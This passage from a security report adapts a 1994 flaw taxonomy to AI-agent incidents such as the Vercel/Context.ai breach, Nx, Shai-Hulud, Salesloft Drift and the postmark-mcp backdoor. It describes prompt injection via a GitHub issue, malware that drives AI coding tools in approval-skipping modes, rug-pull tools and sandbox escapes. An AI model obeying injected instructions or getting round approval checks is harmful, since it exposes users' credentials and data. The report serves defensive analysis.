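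Repairing a flaw does not undo the harm already done. Vercel warned customers that deleting their projects or accounts was not enough, because the stolen keys might still give access to other systems.

### Malware and the condition that let it act

"Lumma malware" is a poor entry for the flaw in the first record, even though the 1994 scheme has classes for Trojan horses and viruses. John Howard, who also wrote a security taxonomy, objected to those classes. *A Software Flaw Taxonomy* reports his argument that the flaw is whatever defect let a virus into the system, not the virus itself.

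Howard's objection matters for the counts in the 1994 collection, where most of the malicious cases are viruses. If he is right, those entries record what exploited the flaws rather than the flaws themselves. He is clearly right about hostile code that arrives from outside. To know what to repair, an organisation needs to record the flaw, such as "any user could overwrite shared programs", rather than just "virus".

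He is less convincing about code that a developer hides in a product before delivery. Thompson's compiler put a trapdoor in the login program, so an attack required no other defect there. When a company installs such a program, the hidden code is the condition that lets someone violate the system's security. Weber, Karger and Paradkar seem to draw a similar line, since their taxonomy drops viruses and Trojan horses but keeps trapdoors and logic bombs as malicious flaws.

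The proposed working rule is to record the condition that let hostile code or text act. If the supplier delivered the component with the hostile code already in it, the code itself is the condition. The rule includes text because an instruction injected into an agent's mailbox raises the same problem as a virus.

Under this rule, Lumma is part of the attack. The flaw would be that a computer with credentials for Context.ai's systems could run a program its user had downloaded with a game cheat. Hudson Rock's findings support that description, but the record should stay provisional because they don't show whether the computer belonged to the company, what protection it had or whether the intruder used the stolen credentials.

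### Viewpoint and level of detail

Even when two analysts agree on the condition, they may describe it so differently that they choose different classes. Bishop and Bailey (1996) made this their main criticism of existing schemes in *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*. They wanted a taxonomy to give each vulnerability exactly one place, as biological taxonomy does for each species. Analysts could then count the known instances of each class and see where to direct effort. If one flaw fits several classes, the counts depend partly on who classified it.

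Their example is xterm, a Unix program that provides a terminal window and can copy the session to a log file the user chooses. It ran with the system's highest privileges, so it could write to any file. To prevent abuse, xterm first checked whether the user was allowed to write to the chosen file, and then opened the file by name. Between those two steps, an attacker could delete the file and make its name point to the system's password file. xterm then added the log to the password file, which let the attacker create an account with full privileges.

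Bishop and Bailey classified this flaw under RISOS, Protection Analysis and a more recent scheme for Unix flaws by Taimur Aslam. Under Aslam's scheme, the flaw's class depends on the viewpoint. For xterm, it was a failure to validate access rights properly. For the attacker's process, the file had the wrong permissions, since the attacker could delete it. For the operating system, it was a serialization error, because the system allowed the file to be deleted after xterm checked it and before xterm opened it.

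The level of abstraction also affects how a flaw is classified. Under Protection Analysis, someone reading the program would say that a value had changed improperly between check and use. Someone reviewing the design might say that the attacker should never have been able to change that directory, and so classify the flaw as a poor choice of protection domain. Both descriptions are true, and they suggest different repairs.

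Bishop and Bailey tested only those three schemes and extended their complaint to later ones in general terms. The complaint probably applies to Landwehr's classes for inadvertent flaws, most of which came from RISOS and Protection Analysis.

*A Software Flaw Taxonomy* answers the criticism about viewpoint by always taking the viewpoint of the flawed system, never the attacker's, and by treating the operating system as just another component. It accepts the criticism about levels of abstraction and allows a flaw to belong in several classes, provided that this results from the flaw itself. For example, if the description of an interface is unclear, the programmer who builds the interface and the one who uses it may understand it differently. One can find and repair such a flaw in more than one place, so more than one class is accurate.

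That answer works for a single system with a single owner. In the Vercel case, "the flawed system" could mean Context.ai's product, Vercel's Google Workspace, Vercel's hosting platform or a customer's project. CyberScoop observed that Vercel and Context.ai each put at least some of the blame on the other. Vercel's bulletin says the incident originated at Context.ai, while Context.ai's statement points to Vercel's settings.

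This report therefore proposes a second working rule, which is to fix the viewpoint before classifying a case. Each record names one system, the organisation responsible for it and the level at which the analyst describes the condition. An analyst working for Vercel might write that the platform left keys readable by default, while one working for a customer might write that a developer forgot to mark a key as sensitive. Both are reasonable records of the same exposure, but they may get different classes and should not be counted together.

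Level also matters for the environment variables, because published accounts disagree about whether they were encrypted. Trend Micro says that Vercel did not encrypt the non-sensitive variables in storage, but also quotes Rauch as saying that Vercel encrypts all variables. OX Security's *Supply Chain Attack Hits Vercel* (2026) also describes the non-sensitive variables as unencrypted. When Vercel introduced the feature, it said in *Sensitive environment variables are now available* that all variables are encrypted and that the sensitive ones can be decrypted only during builds, when the platform prepares a customer's software to run. The bulletin's statement that the attacker decrypted the values fits Vercel's account.

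Despite their differences, all these accounts agree that someone with enough access inside Vercel could read a value unless the customer had marked it sensitive. The record should describe that condition rather than "unencrypted storage", which is probably false and would suggest a repair that would not have stopped this attacker.

### Four records, ready for classification

Context.ai says that another company's service helped its agents act in users' applications, but does not say who stored the stolen tokens or in what form. Wiz says the intruder acquired the "OAuth application credentials", whereas Context.ai mentions only tokens. This matters because a token gives access to one user's account, while the application's own credentials might have helped the intruder renew tokens for many users. Context.ai also does not say in its statement whether it revoked any tokens in March, and closing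 a server does not cancel tokens already copied from it.

The scope of the grant is also unclear. "Allow All" may only mean that the employee accepted everything the application requested, which could be less than everything Google offers. OX Security describes the grant as full read access to Google Drive, given through Context.ai's browser extension. But according to Blasco's findings in The Hacker News, the extension had a separate grant for reading Drive files, under a different identifier from the application Vercel named. An analyst should write "broad permissions, exact scopes unknown".

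By the repair test in step 3, this case may have two flaws, because deleting the grant would leave the setting that let employees make such grants, and changing the setting might leave the existing grant in force. But the evidence for the setting comes from Context.ai, which had an interest in pointing to it and wrote only that it "appear[s]" to have allowed the grant. Until Vercel confirms it, the setting can stay as a note in the record of the grant.

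| Record | The flaw | System and viewpoint | Main doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A computer holding credentials for Context.ai's systems could run an untrusted download | Context.ai's staff computers, as Context.ai manages them | Whether the intruder used these credentials; who owned the computer |
| B | An intruder in Context.ai's AWS environment could obtain users' OAuth tokens in a usable form | Context.ai's consumer product, as Context.ai ran it | Who stored the tokens and how; whether the intruder also had the application's credentials |
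| C | A standing grant gave an outside application broad permissions on a Vercel company account | Vercel's Google Workspace, as Vercel configured it | Exact scopes; whether Vercel's settings allowed any employee to make such a grant |
| D | Customers' variables stayed readable after saving unless the customer marked them sensitive | Vercel's hosting platform, as Vercel designed it | How the attacker got the internal access needed to read them |

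Record D also needs a date, because it describes Vercel's platform as it stood before 20 April and the product has since changed. On that day Vercel announced that new variables would be sensitive by default, according to The Hacker News, although Trend Micro wrote that developers still had to choose the setting for each variable. Vercel's *Environment variables now use Config and Secret types* explains that the company later replaced the "sensitive" switch with a choice between two types. Vercel's *Config and Secret environment variables*, last updated in August 2026, says that members with access can still read a Config value after saving it, but nobody can read back a Secret. A developer who stores an API key as Config today therefore recreates the exposure by choosing the wrong type, not by leaving a switch untouched.

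## Assigning genesis: how the flaw entered

To assign genesis, an analyst asks what the people who introduced the flaw did and what they wanted. If someone planted the flaw to do harm, it is malicious. If nobody planted it to do harm, but someone chose the feature or setting that contains it, it is intentional but non-malicious. Any other flaw is inadvertent, and the analyst then picks the kind of mistake. The classes come from Landwehr's 1994 taxonomy, while the order of the questions and the tests for answering them are this report's proposals.

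The question of whether someone planted the flaw comes before the question of whether someone chose it. Saboteurs also make choices, so in the reverse order a hidden trapdoor would count as a chosen feature. The question about choice needs a strict test because people write nearly every line of a system on purpose, and under a loose test no flaw would count as a mistake.

This procedure works only when an analyst can establish a flaw's origin without asking why a model acted as it did. Injected instructions need separate treatment, as do harmful actions that a model chose.

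### Planted code: Nx and Shai-Hulud

Nx is a tool for building software. Developers install it about six million times a week from npm, the largest registry of JavaScript packages. On 26 August 2025, attackers used a token stolen from the project to publish malicious versions, which stayed available for four hours. According to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the project's own account, a script in these versions ran after installation. It searched the developer's machine for sensitive data, tried to use AI tools such as Claude and Gemini, and uploaded the results to public GitHub repositories.

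For a developer who installed one of these versions, the script is the flaw, because the package arrived with it through the supplier's usual channel. Nobody writes such a script by accident, so the flaw is malicious. It is a Trojan horse because the package passed for a build tool while using the developer's rights to collect her keys. As far as the main analyses show, it did not copy itself into other packages, so it belongs in the non-replicating subclass. In a record written for the Nx project, the flaws would be in the project's release process, and the malicious packages would be what the attackers did with a stolen token.

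*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) reports that 2,349 credentials were stolen from 1,079 developer machines. Both numbers match GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity attack* (2025), but GitGuardian found the 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 of the public repositories that the script had created, although its summary also refers to 1,079 developer systems. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that some users had several repositories because they ran the malicious package more than once, and that over 1,700 users had secrets leaked. A case record should therefore say "2,349 secrets in 1,079 repositories" and not give a number of machines.

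The AI tools contributed little to the theft. The script prompted them to list files that might hold secrets, but GitGuardian found that they did so on only 95 of 366 targeted systems. Wiz examined more than 20,000 files leaked through these searches and found fewer than 100 distinct valid secrets. Ordinary scanning probably found most of the other stolen secrets. The flaw's genesis would be the same if every AI tool had refused the request.

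Shai-Hulud, which appeared on npm in September 2025, spreads by itself, which makes it a replicating Trojan horse under the 1994 scheme. It collects credentials from a developer's machine, logs in to npm as that developer, adds its code to other packages and publishes them, according to CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency. It had compromised over 500 packages by the time of the alert. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) reports 796 in a second wave that November.

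The scheme labels that class "virus", but most reports call Shai-Hulud a worm. Landwehr and colleagues note that "worm" often means a program that creates new files or processes to hold its code instead of changing existing ones. Shai-Hulud does some of both. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, an April 2026 wave added new files to each package and edited an existing file so that the new ones would run. An analyst doesn't have to choose between the two names, because the scheme has only one class for Trojan horses that replicate.

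That version also collected configuration files for Claude and MCP tools, which often contain keys. Ganesan cites a survey that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, 2,117 of them valid.

A version from May 2026 should also get a secondary class. It leaves a background program on the machine that keeps checking whether the stolen GitHub token still works and deletes the user's files if someone has revoked it. This program is a logic bomb, which Landwehr and colleagues expected that a Trojan horse of either kind might contain. The record would read "virus (logic bomb)". *Shai-Hulud Descendant Surfaces in Malicious Ruby Gem That Steals Credentials* (Pandya, 2026) reports the same technique in a Ruby package that also tampers with AI coding tools.

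Someone published the worm's source code on 12 May 2026, so later infections could come from almost anyone. Genesis depends only on whether somebody planted the code, not on the attacker's identity.

Provenance and the name on a change can both mislead on that point. Provenance is a signed record of which pipeline built a package. The malicious Nx versions had none, which showed the maintainers that they had not come from the project's own pipeline. But when attackers hijacked the release pipeline of TanStack, a family of web-development libraries, on 11 May 2026, the malicious packages carried valid provenance. Unit 42 points out that provenance identifies the pipeline but can't show whether it was compromised. The TanStack attackers also put the name of Claude's GitHub application on their code, and an analyst who believed it would have mistaken sabotage for a coding agent's error.

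### Broad grants and missing approval prompts

Suppose one person gives an agent broad permissions so that it never has to stop and ask for more access, and another switches off the approval prompts because they slow the work down. Both flaws belong in the intentional but non-malicious class because each person made the choice deliberately and meant no harm.

The 1994 paper supports this reading. Landwehr and colleagues say that efforts to be "efficient" and functional requirements written without regard to security can both produce intentional but non-malicious flaws in source code. They also describe a loophole that designers create when operators, who can't wait for repairs, press for a way to change programs on site.

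Many security analysts would call such settings misconfiguration. Unit 42 uses that word for a setting that helped the TanStack attackers. The project had told npm to accept packages from anywhere in its repository, when it could have named one workflow (an automated job) on a protected branch. There is a good case for the word. The setting has a safer value, a scanner can find the unsafe one, and neither fact depends on what anyone was thinking. Motives are hard to establish, and plenty of people who leave a setting broad have never thought about it. Even the 1994 collection offers a precedent, since Landwehr and colleagues classified the Unix mail directory that any user could write to as inadvertent. (They mainly blamed the mail program, though, and their classification doesn't rest on any site having wanted an open directory.)

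The label "misconfiguration" leaves out how the setting came to be wrong, which is what genesis describes. It therefore combines two cases that the 1994 scheme separates. Someone who didn't know what a setting did will probably change it once told, but someone who switched off the prompts because they were slow will probably do it again unless the prompts improve.

Still, the objection is right about many individual cases, so the class needs a rule. The rule proposed here treats a broad setting as intentional if someone knew what access it gave, could have chosen less, and chose the broad one anyway, even if that person didn't foresee the danger. If nobody knew what the setting allowed or ever looked at it, the flaw is inadvertent. Good evidence of a choice would be a consent screen that described the access, a command option explicitly named for skipping permissions, or a comment giving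 the reason. Without such evidence, the analyst should write "inadvertent" with a question mark. The mail directory suggests identification and authentication as the subclass.

TanStack's setting gets that question mark, because Unit 42 doesn't report whether the maintainers had considered the narrower option.

### The rule applied to Nx's release process

Strumpflohner lists three conditions that together let the attackers steal the publishing token. They make a good test because one project's settings have different origins.

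One was a workflow that checked the titles of pull requests, the changes that contributors propose. It inserted each title into a command without cleaning it, so any commands in the title would run. The Nx team, quoted in Socket's *Shai-Hulud Strikes Again*, said the lines were only meant to print the titles, so this flaw is inadvertent, specifically a validation error. The workflow also used a trigger that gave outsiders' pull requests the project's own permissions. Somebody had chosen that trigger, but Xebia's *GitHub Actions learnings from the recent Nx hack* concludes that nobody involved knew it was dangerous. Choosing a trigger without knowing what access it gives is a mistake under the rule.

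Xebia also noticed a marker in the change indicating that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had generated the workflow. Even if the marker is genuine, the flaw's class stays the same. The people who accepted the code wanted a check on titles, and nobody wanted the flaw, so the analyst can classify it without knowing why the model wrote the code that way.

Another condition was a setting that gave workflows permission to write to the repository as well as read it. This was GitHub's default until February 2023, when GitHub narrowed it for new repositories only, and Nx's repository kept the old setting. The flaw is inadvertent for Nx, with a question mark, because there is no sign that anyone there chose the setting. It would be intentional but non-malicious for GitHub, which chose the default.

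The maintainers had also enabled manual starts for the workflow that published packages, so they could publish from pull requests. This also let programs start the workflow, and the attackers' program used it that way. Like sendmail's debugging option, the feature was a deliberate choice, so the flaw is intentional but non-malicious. The classification needs a question mark because Strumpflohner doesn't say whether the maintainers knew that programs could start the workflow.

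### Who chose the access?

In the Vercel case, record C concerns the employee's "Allow All" grant to Context.ai. The label makes it clear that the access is broad, so the best class is intentional but non-malicious. This class also needs a question mark, because the consent screen may have offered nothing narrower. If so, Context.ai chose the breadth and the employee only accepted it. The class for record D is more certain because Vercel itself made readable variables the default, so the flaw is intentional but non-malicious from Vercel's viewpoint. Nothing published about records A and B shows whether anyone chose those conditions. An analyst can leave them partly unclassified, as Landwehr and colleagues did with some of their own cases.

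Ganesan describes a 2025 incident in which a malicious issue (a report filed on a public GitHub repository) led an agent to copy material from private repositories into a public pull request. The agent's token covered every repository its user could reach. That broad access is a separate flaw from the injected instruction and gets its own record. It is intentional if the user could have limited the token to one repository and chose not to, but Ganesan's summary doesn't make clear whether that happened. The same question arises well beyond this case. In an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers that Ganesan cites, 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. Before classifying a key's broad access as intentional, an analyst should check whether the service offered a narrower key.

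Missing prompts raise a similar problem. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) cites a review of 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks, which found that people often had to choose between unrestricted access to files and work that kept stopping for approval. Someone who picks unrestricted access has still chosen it, but the record should mention how poor the alternative was, because the vendor designed it.

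Vendors may not regard this as a flaw in their product. Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest, had a category for coding agents, and its rules excluded any exploit that needed "unsafe or permission-less modes". That exclusion makes sense for judging whether the product is defective. But for an organisation that runs an agent in such a mode, the missing prompts are a flaw if they let an attacker violate the organisation's requirements.

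Sometimes the attacker turns off the approval prompts. Wiz's *s1ngularity* reports that the planted Nx script started the AI tools in modes that skip approval. The developer didn't choose those modes, so the missing prompts are part of the attack and don't get a separate intentional record.

### Classifying mistakes

If nobody planted the flaw or knowingly chose it, the analyst moves on to the 1994 classes for inadvertent flaws. Public vulnerability entries help, though they often describe the result of a flaw in more detail than the mistake behind it. (The CVE numbers below identify entries in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities.)

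**Validation.** CVE-2025-53773 is a command-injection flaw in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio 2022. In a command injection, a program passes on input without removing the parts that another program will treat as commands. Landwehr and colleagues classified the same kind of mistake, in the Unix program that missed some command separators, as a validation error. Tool permissions can fail this way too. Rashidi describes a test of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands collected from GitHub, in which between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. The people who wrote the lists chose which commands to forbid but didn't mean to leave gaps, so the gaps are inadvertent.

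**Serialization.** When Claude Code starts in an unfamiliar project, it shows a dialog asking whether the user trusts the project. In versions before 1.0.111, code from the project could run before the user had accepted (CVE-2025-59536). Rashidi treats this as a race between a check and an action, which would make it a serialization error. The 1994 definition is slightly narrower because it requires components that run independently of each other. Landwehr and colleagues allow a flaw without such components to count as a validation error, a class that also includes checks in the wrong place. The class therefore depends on whether the project's code raced the trust dialog or the program ran its steps in the wrong order. Rashidi's description doesn't settle this, so a fair entry would be "serialization?" with validation as the secondary class.

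A related flaw, CVE-2026-21852, let a malicious repository send out data, including API keys, before the user had confirmed trust. Both flaws should get the same class, because they arise before the user's decision takes effect and waiting for that decision would probably repair both. CVE-2026-21852 could be called a domain error, since the keys leaked from the user's side to the repository's, but that would separate it from a flaw that probably has the same repair.

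**Domain.** Ganesan's examples of attacks on coding agents in 2025 and 2026 include escapes from sandboxes that limited where an agent could write. A flaw in such a barrier is a domain error, but the summary doesn't explain how the escapes worked, so this classification is tentative. An older flaw, with a 2024 CVE number, shows the mechanism more clearly. It was in runc, a program that many agent sandboxes depend on to run software in isolated containers. Runc leaked an open reference to a directory on the host machine, which a specially made container could use to reach the host's files. The 1994 collection includes a similar flaw, in which a system call refused a request but left the authorization file open.

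**Identification and authentication.** Ganesan also mentions settings files in repositories that bypassed an agent's trust prompts. An agent runtime that applies such a file follows an instruction about its own security without checking whether the file's author was authorized to give it. This example, again, fits the class only tentatively. Ganesan gives no CVE number, and the example may overlap with the Claude Code flaws above.

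**Boundary condition.** This class has no confirmed agent case yet. None of the four vulnerabilities that Rashidi confirmed in the US National Vulnerability Database is a boundary error, and none of Ganesan's five incidents clearly involves one. The closest match is a general risk, not a documented vulnerability. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, lists unbounded resource consumption among its top ten risks for applications built on language models. An agent runtime that let one task make unlimited paid calls would be an example.

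### The procedure as a table

Each flaw gets the genesis class of the first row that fits, reading the rows in order. A question mark means the evidence is thin, and a blank class means there is none.

| Question | Class |
|---|---|
| Did someone plant code that copies itself? | Malicious: replicating Trojan horse (virus) |
| Did someone plant other hostile code? | Malicious: non-replicating Trojan horse, trapdoor, or logic or time bomb |
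| Did someone know what access or behaviour a feature or setting allowed, have a narrower option, and choose it anyway? | Intentional but non-malicious |
| Did a program act before a check had finished, or did something change between check and use? | Inadvertent: serialization |
| Did a program fail to check who was asking, or with what authority? | Inadvertent: identification and authentication |
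| Did a program fail to check its input properly? | Inadvertent: validation |
| Did a barrier between two protected areas leak? | Inadvertent: domain |
| Did a program fail to enforce a limit on size or resources? | Inadvertent: boundary condition |
| Was it some other mistake that an attacker could exploit? | Inadvertent: other logic error |

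## Assigning time: when the flaw entered

The 1994 scheme divides time of introduction into development, maintenance and operation. The first two still suit an agent's software, but operation is harder to apply because an agent gets most of its authority after its software is running.

Landwehr and colleagues used the category "operation" for flaws introduced through patches to running software, and all nine of their cases in it are malicious code. They expected that ordinary users, or an intruder with a stolen password, might make such changes too, but in every variant somebody alters a program. When the employee connects her mailbox to her assistant, the agent gains access to her mail while the runtime, the tool servers and the model stay unchanged. It can also gain a tool when she connects another tool server, or save a false statement in its memory, without any patch.

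Such flaws fit no class under a strict reading of the 1994 definition. An analyst could broaden the definition to cover everything after release, but that would put a worm and a user's hasty click on a consent screen in the same class, even though different people could have prevented each.

### Subdividing operation

Landwehr and colleagues accepted that maintenance and operation probably overlap in time, but separated them because they are different activities. The subdivisions of operation below are this report's proposal and follow the same principle. The first keeps the 1994 meaning, and the other six are new.

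| Subdivision | The flaw enters when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Software change | Someone alters or replaces a running program outside the owner's change control | A tool server updates itself to a hostile version |
| Issue | A service creates a credential or account with the wrong power, lifetime or holder | The ticket service issues a key for all projects instead of one |
| Consent | A person approves a grant, a tool or a standing permission | The employee lets an assistant that only summarises mail send it too |
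| Session | A condition arises that will end with the session | She turns off approval prompts for one task |
| Memory | Someone or something writes to a store that later sessions read | The agent saves a stranger's address as the finance team's |
| Delegation | An agent passes authority to another agent or program | A sub-agent that only summarises receives a token for sending |
| Revocation | The reason for some authority ends but the authority stays usable | The employee changes jobs and the old token still works |

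Consent and issue are easy to confuse because the authorization server usually issues the token within seconds of the user's consent. If the token matches what the user approved and she approved too much, the flaw entered at consent. If the server created a token with more permissions than she approved, the flaw entered at issue. The date of consent is usually more useful, since a refresh token can be used to get new access tokens for months after a single approval.

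Revocation flaws differ from the others because they enter when somebody fails to act. Such a flaw dates from the day the reason for the authority ended, or the day someone able to cancel the authority learned of a theft. The Protection Analysis project of the 1970s listed incomplete revocation of access among its naming errors, but treated it as a type of error rather than a time when flaws enter.

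### Entry and exploitation

Under the rule proposed here, an analyst dates a flaw to the event that first created it and records later uses of the flaw in the description of the attack. Incident reports usually give the date of the attack, and an analyst in a hurry will copy that date into the time field. To test a date, the analyst can ask whether the flaw would have existed without the attacker. If it would have, the attacker's actions can't determine its date.

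For example, a flaw in Claude Code let a project's code run before the user had accepted the trust dialog. Attackers could exploit it only around the moment of consent, but it entered Claude Code's own software during development or maintenance. Every user of the affected versions had the flaw, even those who never opened a hostile project.

Sometimes an attacker creates a new condition during an attack, such as an extra account for getting back in. That condition would not exist without the attacker, so it gets its own record, dated to the day the attacker created it.

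When no one has published a date, the record should give a range of dates. The Vercel employee's grant to Context.ai belongs in the consent category. The employee must have approved it between June 2025, when Context.ai released the product, and March 2026, when it shut the product down. Context.ai hasn't said when, or if, it cancelled the stolen tokens, so it is unknown whether it also left a revocation flaw.

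### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift is an AI chat agent that the sales-software company Salesloft provides for customers' websites. Customers could connect it to other services, including Salesforce, where companies keep records about their customers. In August 2025 attackers used OAuth tokens stolen from Drift to copy those records. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported Google's findings in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. Salesloft's *Trust Center* has the company's notices and a summary of the investigation by Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google.

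| Date in 2025 | What happened | Place in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown; different for each customer | A customer connects Drift to Salesforce or Google Workspace, which issues tokens | Consent and issue |
| 22 March | The intrusion begins, according to Mandiant | Attack |
| March to June | The intruders use Salesloft's GitHub account to download code, add a guest user and set up workflows | Attack; the guest user is a new flaw |
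| Unknown; by 8 August | They enter Drift's AWS environment and obtain customers' tokens | Attack |
| 8 to 18 August | They export data from customers' Salesforce accounts | Attack and harm |
| 9 August | They read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts | Attack and harm |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's Salesforce tokens | Repair |
| 28 August | Google confirms the theft of tokens for Drift Email, a separate integration, and announces that it has revoked them | Repair |
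| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline | Repair |

The two dates an analyst would most want, when the tokens were issued and when they were stolen, are missing. Salesloft places the theft after the attackers entered GitHub, and it must have happened before the first misuse. Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach* notes that Salesloft also did not explain how the attackers got into GitHub, so whatever flaw let them in remains unknown.

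The attackers presented the tokens to Salesforce themselves and did not need to steer the chat agent, so even a complete log of the chat window would not have shown the attack. They ran queries to count the records and then to export them. Salesloft told its partners that genuine Drift traffic comes only from a known list of addresses, whereas the malicious requests came from rented servers and exit points of the Tor anonymity network.

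At least three kinds of flaw need a time of entry. The first is the grant that each customer gave Drift, if it allowed more than the customer's requirements did. This flaw entered when the customer consented, so its date varied by customer. Sophos (2025) reports that Secureworks had decommissioned its Drift instance and all its integrations in April, after the intrusion began but four months before the misuse. A company that stopped using Drift that month but left the grant in place would have had a revocation flaw from then on.

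The second is the condition that let an intruder in Drift's AWS environment obtain working tokens. How a product stores its tokens is normally decided during design, so "development, design?" is a fair entry, with a question mark because Salesloft has not described how Drift stored them.

The third kind is credentials that stayed valid after people knew about the problem. On 20 August Salesloft wrongly told customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce that the issue did not affect them. The Drift Email tokens apparently kept working until Google acted about a week later. This is a revocation flaw that entered on or soon after 20 August. The only known misuse of those tokens was on 9 August, so the delay cannot have caused it. An analyst who dated everything only to "August 2025" would probably blame the late revocation for the earlier misuse.

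API keys took even longer to revoke because Salesloft could not cancel them. Customers who had connected Drift to another service with a key had to revoke it in that service's settings. For any customer who ignored the warning, a revocation flaw dates from the day the warning arrived. The same applies to the passwords and cloud keys that the attackers searched for in the exported Salesforce data, because these also remained usable until their owners cancelled them.

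Reports of the scale also need dates. Google told The Hacker News in August that it knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations, while Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers". In September The Hacker News (2025) counted 22 companies that had confirmed an impact. Neither figure is the number of victims, since the 700 includes organisations that may only have been exposed and the 22 includes only companies that confirmed an impact publicly.

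### Tools that change after approval

A user approves a tool as it exists at the time. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) uses the term "rug pull" for an attack in which the provider maliciously changes what the tool does after the user has approved it.

The npm package postmark-mcp was a tool server that let AI assistants send e-mail through the mail service Postmark. Postmark confirms that an impostor published it under the company's name, released 15 versions to build trust, and then added a backdoor in version 1.0.16 that sent a blind copy of every e-mail to an outside server. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of flaws and malicious packages, also lists 1.0.16 as the first malicious version.

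Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* dates the package's first publication to 15 September 2025 and the malicious version to two days later. All 15 clean versions therefore came out within about two days, and many users may never have had one. That is much faster than the pattern described by Koi, the security company that found the backdoor, in which a tool can be legitimate "for months" before it becomes malicious. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* reports 1,643 total downloads. Koi's estimate of 300 affected organisations rests on a guess that a fifth of weekly downloads were in active use.

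The flaw's genesis is a non-replicating Trojan horse for every user, but the time it entered varies. If a clean copy updated itself to 1.0.16, the flaw entered through a software change in operation. If the organisation tested and installed the update under its own change control, the flaw entered during maintenance. If a user's first copy was already malicious, she approved a hostile tool, and the flaw entered at consent. The developer later deleted the package from npm, but Koi points out that installed copies kept running. Once a user learned of the backdoor, a copy that still held her mail credentials was also a revocation flaw.

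Updates made without malicious intent can also expand what a tool can do. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of Desktop Commander, a tool server that runs commands on the user's computer. Version 0.1.35 added an argument that lets the agent choose which command interpreter to use. The update was backward compatible because every old call still worked, but a rule written to block dangerous commands in one interpreter might not block them in another.

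The study compared successive releases of 39 public MCP servers and found 580 compatible changes to tools' argument schemas. Of these, 412 let the agent pass something it could not pass before. Most of these additions are probably harmless, but at least 76 added or widened an argument with real authority, such as a destination for data. Most of those came from two packages, so the study shows that the problem exists, but not how common it is.

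Ameur and colleagues also examined how eight clients and scanners respond when an approved tool widens. None of the six whose behaviour they could determine asked the user to approve the tool again. VS Code, for instance, ties an approval to the tool's name, so the approval still applies after the change. The failure to ask again is a separate flaw from the change itself, because withdrawing a bad update would not fix it. It entered during the development of the runtime.

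Requiring new approval when a tool's schema widens would not have stopped postmark-mcp, however. Koi found that version 1.0.16 added only one line, so the tool definition the runtime received was presumably unchanged. In tests by Ameur and colleagues, a tool that changed its behaviour but kept the same schema got past every rule, including one that required new approval after any change to the definition.

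A tool can even move to another machine without changing its name. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) found 8,900 servers in the public MCP registry with more than one published version, 370 of which had switched their remote address to a different host under the same registry name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a runtime can distinguish a migration from a takeover. Among servers that changed their registry entry, the median time to the first change was zero days. A record should therefore give the date and version of the tool the user approved as well as its name.

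### Permission checked once in a long task

A *check-then-use gap* is the interval between a program's check and the action that relies on it, as in xterm. Landwehr and colleagues traced such flaws to the programmer's assumption that the checked value could not change in between. An agent may work for hours, so its gap can be much longer than the fraction of a second that was usual in 1994.

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first study of gaps between check and use in agents built on language models. It defines such a gap as a case where an agent validates something external, such as a file or a service's reply, and someone modifies it before the agent uses it. The paper introduces a benchmark of 66 realistic tasks and tests three defences: rewriting the prompt, monitoring the state that the agent checked, and fusing tools so that less can happen between check and use. Together,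 these defences reduced the share of executed runs with such a gap from 12% to 8%.

Permissions can go stale in the same way. Suppose the employee asks her assistant at six in the evening to reorganise several thousand tickets. The runtime checks that she may edit the project and starts work. At eight her manager removes her from the project. At midnight the assistant is still editing, because the runtime is still using the result of its six o'clock check and the ticket service receives only a shared API key.

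The manager's decision at eight was correct, so the flaw did not enter then. To find when it did, an analyst can ask whether a second check at midnight would have stopped the edit. It would have, so the flaw is in the runtime, which was designed to check only once, and it entered during development. If the manager had forgotten to remove her, a second check would still have allowed the edit, and the flaw would belong under revocation. Rashidi argues that check-then-use gaps and changes to MCP tools are instances of one problem, stale validation, which researchers have studied in two separate literatures. The distinction still has some use for assigning time of introduction, because a changed tool usually has a release date, while a single check at the start of a task is there from the beginning.

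A permission can also outlast the part of a task that justified it. This flaw belongs under revocation, because the grant was right when the agent received it. Santos-Grueiro (2026) calls it *Lingering Authority* and tested a remedy for coding agents, a monitor named PORTICO. In one task the agent starts with access to one source file and later needs a second. PORTICO grants access to the second file when the agent reaches that step and withdraws it when the tests pass. A comparison system made the same grants at the same moments but never withdrew them. It allowed all ten attempts to reuse a permission after its step had ended, while PORTICO refused all ten. That result follows almost directly from the design, since only PORTICO revokes anything. The more informative finding is that, in these small tests, the agent completed the tasks equally well with and without revocation.

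Cancelling an agent's task or revoking its token may not stop a job the agent has already placed in another service's queue. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which the owner does both and sees the program exit, yet the job can still run. In the paper's tests, an action already scheduled went ahead when the owner only cancelled the task or only withdrew the authority at its source. It failed when the service carrying out the action had its own barrier.

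If a sub-agent holds a credential that nobody higher up the chain can cancel, the flaw entered at delegation. If someone could have cancelled the credential but didn't, the flaw entered at revocation. The analyst should also record what was still live, such as queued jobs and derived credentials.

### Credentials and agents acquired during a task

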